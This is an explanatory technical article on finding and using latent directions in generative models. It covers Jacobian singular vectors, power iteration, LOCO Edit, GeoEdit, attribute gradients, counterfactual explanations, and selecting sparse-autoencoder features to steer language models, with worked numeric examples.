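| | per unit of z1 | per unit of z2 |
|---|---|---|
| left pixel | 3 | 1 |
| right pixel | 1 | 3 |

Turning up the left lamp by 1 changes the pixels by (3, 1), a distance of √10 or about 3.16, and turning up the right lamp by 1 has an equally large effect. A step of the same length that turns up both lamps, (0.71, 0.71), changes the pixels by (2.83, 2.83), a distance of 4. Turning one lamp up and the other down, (0.71, −0.71), changes them by a distance of only 2. These two distances, 4 and 2, are the largest and smallest that any step of length 1 can produce.

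These two combinations are the right singular vectors of the Jacobian, and 4 and 2 are its singular values. In general, the first right singular vector is the direction in which a small step changes the output most. Each later one has the largest effect among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The resulting changes in the output are also perpendicular to one another. In the room, the first direction controls overall brightness and the second controls the balance between left and right.

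Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, apply this argument to GANs. A small step v changes the output by Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. Among steps of length 1, this squared length is largest along the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. For the room, JᵀJ has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), and its eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the squares of the singular values of J.

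### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the leading right singular vectors without computing the full Jacobian. It starts from a random direction v and repeats three steps:

1. Compute Jv with one forward-mode pass.
2. Multiply the result by Jᵀ with one backward pass. The target score for this pass is the sum of the outputs, each weighted by its entry in Jv, with the weights held fixed.
3. Rescale the new vector to length 1 and use it as the next v.

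In the room example, the first round turns (1, 0) into (10, 6), which rescales to (0.86, 0.51). The next two rounds give (0.75, 0.66) and (0.72, 0.70), close to the first singular vector, (0.71, 0.71). Each round multiplies the part of v along the first singular vector by 16 and the part along the second by 4, so the second part shrinks to a quarter of its previous size relative to the first. Convergence is slow if the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

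To find several directions, the software processes several vectors together and makes them perpendicular to each other after each round. Finding five directions in ten rounds takes 50 forward-mode and 50 backward passes, whereas computing the full Jacobian of a generator with 512 latent coordinates takes 512 forward-mode passes.

Finite differences can replace the forward-mode pass but not the backward pass. A user who can only run the generator therefore has to build the Jacobian one latent coordinate at a time, which takes 513 ordinary forward passes for the same generator.

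### Following a direction through a GAN

A singular vector describes the generator only near the latent code where it was computed. To move farther, Ramesh and colleagues take a small step along the vector, recompute it and repeat, which traces a curved path through latent space. Because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, the procedure flips the new vector if it points backwards.

In a GAN trained on bedrooms, one such path moved the camera smoothly around a room and preserved its contents. In a GAN trained on simple shapes, a path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged it and then began to rotate it. On faces, the leading direction changed the angle of the head at one starting point and changed gender, hair length or hair colour at others. The leading direction therefore had no fixed meaning across the latent space, although each change usually affected only one or two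 attributes.

In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) analyse only the generator's first layer, so the directions they find do not depend on the starting latent code. That layer computes Az + b, so a step n changes its output by An whatever the value of z. Their method, SeFa, uses the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the right singular vectors of A, as directions. It needs no sampled images and takes less than a second per model.

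StyleGAN is a family of GANs that feed the latent code into every layer, so users can choose which layers' weights to analyse. For cars, the early layers mainly controlled rotation, the middle ones shape, and the last ones colour.

SeFa's shortcut leaves out how the later layers change the first layer's output. Suppose the first layer multiplies z1 by 3 and z2 by 1, and the later layers multiply the results by 0.1 and 1, respectively. SeFa ranks z1 first, although the whole generator multiplies z1 by only 0.3 and z2 by 1.

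### Choosing a latent space in a diffusion model

A diffusion model runs its network many times, so researchers must choose which numbers to treat as the latent code. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) uses the activations at the narrowest point of the denoising network, which earlier researchers had named h-space. Power iteration then finds the changes in these activations that most alter the predicted noise, with the noisy image held fixed.

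The resulting directions opened and closed eyes and mouths or raised eyebrows. Haas and colleagues could also restrict the Jacobian to one region of the image. They computed each direction at a single denoising step but applied it at every step. Directions found on one face had similar effects on others. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the activations from many images. This gave directions that made broader changes, such as to pose, age and gender. Random directions of the same length barely changed the image, and longer ones degraded it.

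In concurrent work, Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues started from the noisy image instead. According to Haas and colleagues, this method looks for the changes to the noisy image that most alter a condensed version of the same activations. It therefore measures the size of a change by its effect on the network's internal features, not on pixels. Later comparisons call the method Pullback, after the mathematical term for measuring a step in one space by its effect in another.

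### LOCO Edit

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOCO Edit, a method for changing one part of an image while leaving the rest alone. At every denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image, and removing all of that noise at once gives an estimate of the clean image. LOCO Edit uses the Jacobian of this estimate with respect to the noisy image.

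The method relies on two properties that hold at intermediate noise levels. One is that the Jacobian has low rank at noise levels between about 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. Low rank here means that less than a tenth of the possible directions account for 98% of the total squared singular values. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each, that is at most 307 directions.

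A denoiser's estimate can change when the noisy image moves in some directions but not in others. For example, if every training image has two equal pixels, any difference between them in a noisy image must be noise, so a good denoiser averages them. Moving the noisy image along (1, 1) then changes the estimate, but moving it along (1, −1) does not. Real photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow.

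The direction found here depends on which output is used. The predicted noise is what remains after the model has accounted for the image, so it responds most strongly to (1, −1), the direction that leaves the estimated image unchanged. This problem does not arise for Haas and colleagues because they keep the noisy image fixed, which makes the predicted noise and the estimated image change in proportion.

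The second property is that the estimate is nearly linear in the noisy image. At a noise level of about 0.7, the first-order prediction stayed close to the true output even for steps of length 40. This is weaker evidence of linearity than it appears, because Chen and colleagues compare whole images, including the part that the step does not change. If an image vector has length 50 and the Jacobian completely misses a perpendicular change of length 5, the cosine similarity is still 0.995.

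Chen and colleagues prove versions of both properties for data that lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces. Their theorem limits the Jacobian's rank at every noise level, but the trained networks had high-rank Jacobians at very low and very high noise, so the theorem explains their behavior only at intermediate noise levels.

An edit takes five steps:

1. Run a deterministic sampler backwards from the original image to a noise level of about 0.5 to 0.7.
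2. Mark the region to edit with a mask, and use power iteration to find the five directions that change the estimated image most inside it. Choose one of them.
3. Find the five directions that change the rest of the image most.
4. Remove from the chosen direction any part that lies along those five. This is the null-space projection.
5. Add a multiple of the result to the noisy image and run the sampler forwards again. A negative multiple reverses the edit.

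For example, suppose the noisy image has two coordinates, a and b, and the marked region responds as 4a + 3b while the rest of the image responds as 5a. The unit direction that changes the region most is (0.8, 0.6), which changes the region by 5 but also changes the rest by 4. Since the rest responds only to a, the projection removes the a component and leaves (0, 0.6). This changes the region by only 1.8 but leaves the rest unchanged, and a longer step can make up for the weaker effect.

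The projection requires a low-rank Jacobian. If the rest of the image also responded to b independently of a, every direction would affect it, and the projection would leave nothing. In practice, removing only the five directions that most affect the rest of the image still allows small changes there.

Chen and colleagues compared LOCO Edit with other editors on photographs of faces. In the table, SSIM and LPIPS measure how well an edit preserves the original image. Higher SSIM and lower LPIPS indicate better preservation.

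| Method | Local edit success | SSIM | LPIPS | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 79 seconds |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 120 seconds |
| Asyrp | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 475 seconds |
| Pullback | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 8 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 1 day |

LOCO Edit succeeded far more often than Pullback but took about ten times as long to find a direction. Blended Diffusion, which optimises each image separately to match a text prompt, preserved the original best. However, it sometimes made no visible edit inside the mask, and an unedited image would get a perfect preservation score.

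The success rates come from human raters, who counted an edit as successful if it changed only one major feature, such as the eyes or the hair. This favours methods that use a mask, and Pullback does not use one. The raters also did not have to judge whether the change was useful. Each method's score is based on only 15 directions, so the large gap to Pullback is more convincing than the smaller gap to Blended Diffusion.

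Directions that LOCO Edit found on one face also transferred well to others, changing the same feature in 91% of the raters' judgements. A direction for eyes is shaped like a pair of eyes and sits where the eyes usually are, so transfer works best when the faces are similarly positioned. Applying the eye direction to an image without eyes changed almost nothing.

### Training a generator to separate its factors

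Researchers can train a generator whose coordinates already control separate factors, instead of searching a finished one for directions. Ramesh and colleagues add a training term that aligns the leading singular vectors with the coordinate axes. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the latent codes which attribute varied between images of shapes. Their GAN scored 92%. InfoGAN, an earlier GAN with the same aim, scored 73.5%, and a specially trained VAE scored 99%. The separation was incomplete on faces, where three neighbouring coordinates in one model all affected smiling.

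In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020) define separation differently, so that the effect of changing one coordinate should not depend on the others. In the miniature generator from the first section, pixel 1 is z1 · z2, so the effect of z1 depends on z2. Pixel 2 is z1² − z2, so the effect of each coordinate is independent of the other. The mixed second derivative, an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. The Hessian Penalty for one pixel is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, and the penalty for a whole image is the largest of these sums across its pixels.

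Computing every entry would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues use finite differences along random vectors v whose entries are all 1 or −1:

vᵀHv ≈ (G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)) / ε²

For pixel 1, this gives 2 when v is (1, 1) and −2 when v is (1, −1), while for pixel 2 it gives 2 both times. The diagonal entries contribute the same amount for every v, so only the off-diagonal entries make the result vary. The variance over all such vectors is 4 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, exactly twice the penalty in each case. Peebles and colleagues estimate this variance from two random vectors with a step of 0.1. The finite step lets the method work on piecewise-linear networks, whose exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

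In a GAN fine-tuned on a mixture of shoe photographs and line drawings of shoes, negative values of one coordinate produced drawings and positive values produced photographs. On synthetic scenes that vary in four ways, six of the model's twelve coordinates stopped having much effect, which suggests that the penalty can switch off unneeded coordinates.

The fine-tuned shoe generator also responded more smoothly to small latent steps. Its perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes with such steps, fell from 1,810 to 554. Image quality got slightly worse. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the gap between generated and real images, rose from 14.0 to 17.3. The penalty doesn't guarantee separation. In scenes with two objects, one coordinate changed both objects' colours, although the colours varied independently in the data.

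In *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) penalise overlap between the changes that different coordinates cause. The penalty uses the squared dot product of each pair of Jacobian columns. If every dot product is zero, the columns are perpendicular and the coordinate axes are right singular vectors. They point out that SeFa achieves this only for the first layer, while their training can apply the penalty to several layers. They estimate the penalty from forward differences along random vectors, so they don't have to compute every column.

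The two penalties have different effects in the room with two lamps. The pixels are linear in z1 and z2, so the Hessian Penalty is zero and would not push the generator to change its coordinates. But the Jacobian columns (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 6, so they are not orthogonal. Orthogonal-Jacobian training would therefore push the generator towards coordinates such as brightness and balance, even though the lamps are already independent controls.

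Wei and colleagues argue that their penalty suits factors such as shape, size and rotation, which affect many of the same pixels. In their sample images of the four-factor scenes, the Hessian Penalty spread horizontal position over two coordinates. Their method separated the factors but used two coordinates for colour.

### Estimating directions from nearby images

In *GeoEdit*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) find directions without computing a Jacobian. They make small random changes to the starting noise, run the full sampler on each altered copy and subtract the original image from each result. They then use PCA to find the directions in which these differences vary most. If the changes are small enough for the sampler to be nearly linear, these directions estimate the leading left singular vectors of its Jacobian, which are the changes in the image that the leading right singular vectors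 produce. For the room, the differences would vary twice as much in brightness as in balance, matching the singular values of 4 and 2.

GeoEdit then edits the image in small steps. After each step, it adds some noise and denoises the image again to keep it realistic. It also updates the directions as the image changes. The user controls the strength of an edit by choosing the number of steps. The usual step length is 5 to 10. In one test, single steps longer than about 90 moved the image too far for the denoising to correct it.

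On faces, GeoEdit had an SSIM of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for LOCO Edit, and both had an LPIPS of 0.08. These scores don't show that GeoEdit edits better, because a weaker edit also preserves more of the original image, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a success rate for local edits.

They also measured running times on the same graphics card. GeoEdit with ten noisy copies took 8.4 seconds to set up and 0.5 seconds per edit, while LOCO Edit took 20.4 seconds to set up and 18.6 seconds per edit. The 0.5 seconds seems to cover a single step and its correction. If so, a run of 64 steps, the number Zhang and colleagues normally use, would take about 33 seconds. GeoEdit would still be faster for small adjustments, because the user can continue from the current image.

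PCA can find at most nine directions from ten copies because it subtracts their average. If many directions have similar singular values, the ones GeoEdit finds will depend partly on the random noise.

### Different ways to fill the same gap

Singular vectors can also help a user get varied results from the same prompt. In inpainting, a model fills a missing region of an image, and different random seeds often produce nearly the same filling. Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, look for small changes to the prompt's vectors that most affect the missing region. They use the Jacobian of the predicted noise inside that region with respect to the prompt's vectors. Central differences give products with the Jacobian, and backward passes give products with its transpose.

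Each image in a set gets its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The change to the prompt is strongest at the start of denoising and fades to zero, so the original prompt guides the final steps. The method chooses the size of each image's change from a short list, using the combination that makes the estimated images most different without reducing their match to the prompt too much.

Kenfouo and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.5 and XL, generating five fillings for each of 500 images. The table shows the average similarity within each set of fillings (lower means more varied) and how well the fillings match the prompt (higher is better).

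| Method | Similarity, 1.5 | Prompt match, 1.5 | Similarity, XL | Prompt match, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 0.893 | 32.00 | 0.908 | 32.21 |
| random changes to the prompt vectors | 0.874 | 31.93 | 0.892 | 32.04 |
| optimised changes to the prompt vectors | 0.881 | 31.98 | 0.901 | 32.14 |
| singular directions | 0.850 | 31.88 | 0.879 | 32.11 |

The singular directions gave the most varied fillings on both models but matched the prompt slightly less well than ordinary sampling. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the method chooses its step sizes using a similarity measure closely related to the one used to measure variety. Two other measures of variety also improved, but only slightly. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, rose from 1.17 to 1.24 out of a possible five on the older model.

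For whole images, the singular directions gave the most variety on the XL version, but also the weakest match to the prompt. On the older version, both of the other methods gave more variety than the singular directions.

### Why the largest change may not be meaningful

The calculation does not identify the controls that a person would find natural. The room's designer would probably want one control for each lamp, but the singular vectors combine the lamps into one control for overall brightness and another for the balance between them. If each lamp lit only its own pixel, and both were equally strong, steps of equal size in any direction would change the image by the same amount. Any two perpendicular directions would then be valid singular vectors.

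The measure of change also affects the ranking. Distance in pixel values favours small changes over a large area. If 400,000 values each fall by 0.01, the image moves a distance of 6.3, but if 2,000 values each change by 0.1, it moves only 4.5. A direction that slightly darkens the background can therefore rank above one that adds a pair of glasses.

SeFa did not isolate eyeglasses in one face generator. Moving along the direction that Shen and Zhou matched to eyeglasses raised a classifier's score for glasses by only 0.09 but its score for gender by 0.55. They attribute the failure to how little variation glasses cause.

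A direction that is meaningful for small steps can also lose its meaning over larger ones. When Kenfouo and colleagues moved further along Pullback directions, the images showed harsh outlines and distorted shapes instead of a stronger version of the same edit. Their own directions in the prompt's vectors changed the content more broadly, but large steps could reduce image quality too.

A person has to look at the images to decide what each direction does, and the leading directions may not include the wanted change. Chen and colleagues report that LOCO Edit could not easily find a direction for adding glasses on its own, so they used a text prompt to specify the change.

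## How is a chosen attribute raised or lowered?

The methods in the previous section find directions first, and a person then works out what each direction changes. If the user already knows which attribute to change, such as a smile, a classifier that scores it can supply the direction. The gradient of that score with respect to the latent code gives the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest.

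### Passing the gradient through the generator

Let G turn a latent code z into an image x, and let f score the attribute in that image. The chain rule gives

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓf

where J is the Jacobian of the generator. The vector ∇ₓf is the classifier's plain gradient, with one number per pixel value. Multiplying it by Jᵀ gives one number per latent coordinate: how much that coordinate changes each pixel, times how much the pixel changes the score, added up over all pixels. One backward pass through both networks computes this without building J. The update is

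z ← z + η · ∇_z f(G(z))

where η sets the size of the step, and a negative η lowers the attribute. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) repeats this update until the classifier gives the desired score. Editing a real photograph first requires a latent code that reproduces it, which comes from an encoder or from a search.

A step can also move attributes that the user wanted to keep. Suppose a generator draws a face with two pixels:

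mouth = 2 · z1

wrinkles = z1 + z2 + 0.5 · z1²

The smile classifier adds the two pixels, because smiling creases the skin, and an age classifier uses only the wrinkle pixel. At z = (0, 0), the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the smile gradient is their sum, (3, 1), and the age gradient is the second row, (1, 1). A step along the smile gradient with η = 0.1 moves the code to (0.3, 0.1). This raises the smile score by 1.045 but also raises the age score by 0.445.

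As in LOCO Edit, projection removes the unwanted part, here the part of the smile gradient that lies along the age gradient:

(3, 1) − (4/2) · (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The 4 is the dot product of the two gradients, and the 2 is the squared length of the age gradient. The new direction is perpendicular to the age gradient, so to first order it leaves age unchanged. Moving to (0.5, −0.5) raises the smile score by 1.125 and the age score by 0.125. The remaining age increase comes from the curved term in the wrinkles. Recomputing both gradients each time z1 rises by 0.1 reduces this increase further. After five such steps, the smile score is up by 1.025 and the age score by 0.025.

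Projection protects only the attributes that someone chose to score. When the two gradients are nearly parallel, it also requires a longer step, which makes curvature matter more.

### Latent Shift

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) used the attribute gradient to explain chest X-ray classifiers. They trained an autoencoder separately from the classifier to compress an image into a latent code and reconstruct the image from that code. Their method, Latent Shift, computes the gradient of the diagnosis score once, shifts the latent code along it by several amounts, and decodes an image at each point. The images range from a 30% lower prediction to a 5% higher one and form a short video in which, for instance, an enlarged heart shrinks. To produce a still map, the method takes the largest change at each pixel.

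On one classifier, Latent Shift's maps for enlarged hearts had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.33 with boxes drawn by experts, compared with 0.35 for plain gradients. For collapsed lungs, neither Latent Shift nor any of the three gradient methods scored above 0.03 on that classifier. One of the radiologists who later viewed the explanations suspected that the model was detecting the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

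Two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, once with three kinds of gradient map and once with Latent Shift videos. The videos raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. They did not help the radiologists catch the wrong predictions. Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in false positives to fall, but it rose by 0.04, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

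### When only the score changes

The main failure of attribute gradients is a step that raises the classifier's score while the visible attribute stays the same. Following the gradient directly in pixel space usually does this, through many changes too small to see. A generator makes it harder but does not rule it out. Suppose a generator draws

mouth = z1

texture = 0.2 · z2

and the classifier computes mouth + 10 · texture. The latent gradient is (1, 2). Raising the score by 1 moves the code by (0.2, 0.4), which changes the mouth by 0.2 and the texture by 0.08. The texture accounts for 0.8 of the rise, although few people would notice it. If the generator had no coordinate for texture, the mouth would have to change by the full 1.

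This is why Cohen and colleagues rely on the decoder as a guard, and why the size of the latent code matters. Their edits were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease when the code was large, and the images lost details such as ribs when it was very small. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers after viewing the results. Overlap with the experts' outlines would have been a poor guide to this choice, because larger codes gave maps that overlapped better but videos that were worse.

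*LeapFactual* (2025) describes a related problem. The search typically stops once the image crosses the classifier's learned boundary, which may lie short of the true boundary between the classes. The gradient can also fade during the search. LeapFactual instead uses flow matching, a technique related to diffusion that learns a path between two distributions. Moving along the path removes class information from the latent code, and moving back adds class information again.

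Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, prune the classifier's gradient. A visual explanation method first identifies the region that matters, and a latent diffusion model keeps the edited image realistic. They designed the method for ordinary classifiers, and it does not use a second model that resists adversarial changes.

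*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) avoids gradient steps altogether. It trains a linear probe with weights w to imitate the classifier, then shifts the latent code z along a chosen direction v by

−2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

which exactly reverses the sign of the probe's score. If w · z is 0.5 and w · v is 0.25, the shift is −4v and the new score is −0.5. A direction that hardly affects the probe makes the denominator tiny and the shift enormous. The edit also depends on how well the probe copies the classifier. With any of these remedies, it is worth checking the result with people, or with a classifier that played no part in the edit.

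### Channels that act on one region

Another way to limit side effects is to pick controls that act on only one part of the image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for such controls in StyleGAN2, whose face generator has 6,048 style channels that each scale one internal feature map. Their procedure ranks channels by gradients:

1. Generate an image and compute how strongly each channel affects each position on a 32 by 32 grid.
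2. Label the regions of the image, such as hair and mouth, with a segmentation program.
3. Keep each channel's strongest positions, as many as the region contains, and measure their overlap with the region.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 images, and keep the channels that match the same region in most of them.

The procedure found 1,871 such channels for faces, 913 for cars and 421 for bedrooms. Most of the face channels controlled clothes or hair. Separate channels controlled whether the ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues judged between four and ten of the ten most localised channels in each region of the face to be meaningful.

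A high overlap shows where a channel acts but not what it does. To find the channel for a named attribute, Wu and colleagues collected 10 to 30 images that have it and looked for channels whose values differed consistently from the average. For smiles, sideburns and grey hair, with 20 examples, a correct channel ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search was limited to channels active in the right region. This second step relies on correlation rather than gradients, and the region filter removes many false matches.

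Wu and colleagues measured side effects with a score called Attribute Dependency. They edited each image until a classifier's logit for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, then recorded how much the logits for other attributes had changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel had smaller side effects than using the directions from two earlier methods. One of those methods, InterFaceGAN, needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples per attribute. But only 16 of 26 attributes had their own channel. The others, such as "young" and "chubby", involve many features of a face.

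### Switching units off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) first looked for units (channels inside the generator) that are active where a particular object appears. A unit can be active near trees without helping to draw them, so they then forced sets of units to zero or to a high value and counted the tree pixels in the resulting images. The difference between the two counts is the average causal effect.

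There are too many possible sets of 20 units out of 512 to test each one, so Bau and colleagues gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find the settings with the largest effect. A penalty kept the settings low for units that contributed little. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to produce chairs as an essential part of a conference room.

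They also spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used images that strongly activated the flawed units, so the improvement over all images would be smaller.

Switching on the same units may have an effect in one context but not in another. Forcing 20 door units on at one position in a picture of a church could add a door that matched the building's style and angle. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed the signal.

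### Prompts and images as targets

A text-to-image model can supply the target itself. For the text-guided version of LOCO Edit, Chen and colleagues use the difference between two prompts. At one noise level, the model estimates the clean image twice from the same noisy image, once with "portrait of a man" and once with "portrait of a man with glasses" added. The difference d between the estimates shows what the extra words change. The method pulls this difference back to the noisy image with

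v = Jᵀd

where J is the Jacobian of the estimate with the editing prompt. This is the attribute gradient again, with d in place of the classifier's gradient. A mask restricts d to the chosen region, and the null-space projection described earlier protects the rest. Only one denoising step needs differentiating, which avoids the memory cost of the full sampler.

The pulled-back direction does not reproduce d exactly. If J multiplies one kind of change by 4 and another by 1, and d contains equal amounts of both, then v is (4, 1) and the estimate moves by (16, 1). The edit is therefore weighted towards the changes that J amplifies most. Chen and colleagues show examples of text-guided edits but report success rates only for the unsupervised version.

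Prompts can also provide directions without gradients. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) records the activations in the denoiser's middle layer for a prompt and averages them over a concept such as "curly hair". Adding the average during later generations gives the new images that attribute.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, use differences between images of the same prompt, so nobody has to name the attribute in advance. For a concept such as "cat", the method works as follows:

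1. Generate 10,000 images from "A picture of a cat".
2. Pick two of them, add noise to the first, and let the model estimate the clean image.
3. Compute the squared distance between this estimate and the second image.
4. Backpropagate the distance to the embedding of the word "cat".
5. Repeat this for 10,000 pairs, and split the gradients into common directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Adding one of these directions to the embedding of "cat" changes the cats in images generated afterward. For large models, Skierś and colleagues collect gradients only at the highest noise level, where almost nothing of the first image remains, so each gradient mainly reflects the difference between the model's average prediction and the second image.

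They tested the method on a small model that draws shapes with known variations, such as colour and size. The recovered directions covered 94% to 97% of the true ones. About 95% of the recovered space was correct for squares and triangles, but only 73% for circles, which vary in six ways. On SDXL, a large model, the directions changed images about three times as much as random directions of the same length. This is a weak comparison, because a random direction among 2,048 coordinates usually puts little weight on the few that matter.

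SDXL-DMD is a faster version of SDXL that produces less varied images. Applying random combinations of three SAE directions brought its images closer to SDXL's, lowering the FID from 38.8 to 19.9 for cats and from 86.9 to 38.9 for people, but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for monsters. Some directions have no clear meaning, and changing one word's embedding can alter other objects in the scene.

### From a latent concept back to pixels

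Concept saliency maps run in the opposite direction. They start from a concept in latent space and show which input pixels express it. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, developed them for variational autoencoders, which have no class scores to explain. The concept vector for "smiling" is the average latent code of smiling faces minus the average code of the others. The concept score of a new image is the dot product

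concept score = (code of the image) · (concept vector)

and the map is the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels. If the concept vector is (2, −1) and an image has the code (3, 1), the score is 5. The gradient passes through the encoder, not the decoder, so the map shows which pixels make the encoder place the image near "smiling". It doesn't show which pixels the decoder would change.

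Brocki and Chung trained a model on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and used 2,000 images per attribute for the averages. The maps highlighted hats and eyebrows. For smiles, they highlighted either the mouth and chin or the teeth and cheeks, depending on the rule for the backward pass. Brocki and Chung then added coloured squares to some photographs. The concept score separated images with a blue or black square from images without one, but the map highlighted only the blue squares. The concept vector had evidently captured the black squares, so the fault lay in the gradient calculation. A likely cause is that the backward-pass rules block the signal wherever the input is zero, as it is for black.

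### Choosing features to steer a language model

Researchers also train SAEs on the activations of language models. Each dictionary item, or feature, has its own direction. To steer the text, they add a multiple of that direction to the activations or, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does, hold the feature at a chosen value while the model generates text. Researchers usually find a feature for "hair" by looking for one that is active on text about hair. As with GAN units, this activity does not show that the feature makes the model write about hair.

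In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature by its effect on the model's output. They amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record how far the words associated with the feature rise in rank and probability. Computing this output score takes one forward pass per feature. In Gemma 2 models, features in early layers mostly responded to particular input words, features with high output scores appeared mainly in later layers, and few features had both properties.

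The table shows results on AxBench, a test that combines ratings for the concept, fluency and obedience to the instructions. Higher is better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a method that trains extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
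| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's result, but compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered averages exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, so the filter does not help a user who wants one of those concepts. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt still worked best.

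Features can also be chosen by their gradients. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranks features using gradients from the output and reports that the top ones steer better than features chosen by activation alone. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why the two rankings can differ. As in the earlier example of two features that are always equal, a feature's activation can predict the output perfectly even though the model doesn't use it. Its gradient is then 0, which correctly indicates that steering with the feature wouldn't change the output.

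Guo and colleagues score a feature by the gradient times the planned change, averaged over prompts, which is the estimate used in attribution patching. On four language models, they compared this score with a linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation. When they switched off single features, the gradient score predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did badly partly because it uses only the activation at the last token, so it predicts no change for features that are active only earlier, which counts as an error in this test.

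The gradient was also better for choosing which features to steer. Guo and colleagues measured the steering effects of candidate features from FDFI, a statistical test based on activations, and checked which methods ranked the strongest feature first. Over 28 comparisons, the gradient did so 16 times, FDFI three times and the probe once. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the probe, in every task and model. Their average effect was also larger than that of sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. These tests measure the effect on one answer's probability, not the quality of the text, and they do not include the output score of Arad and colleagues.

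The effects of steering also depend on its strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that steering is never perfectly targeted. In its example, steering a feature whose direction lies close to many others made the model refuse requests at a much lower strength than steering an isolated feature did. Guo and colleagues found that their gradient estimates remained useful up to a feature's highest natural activation. At five times that strength, most estimates were off by more than half their own value, so a feature chosen by gradient still needs to be tested at the strength the user intends.
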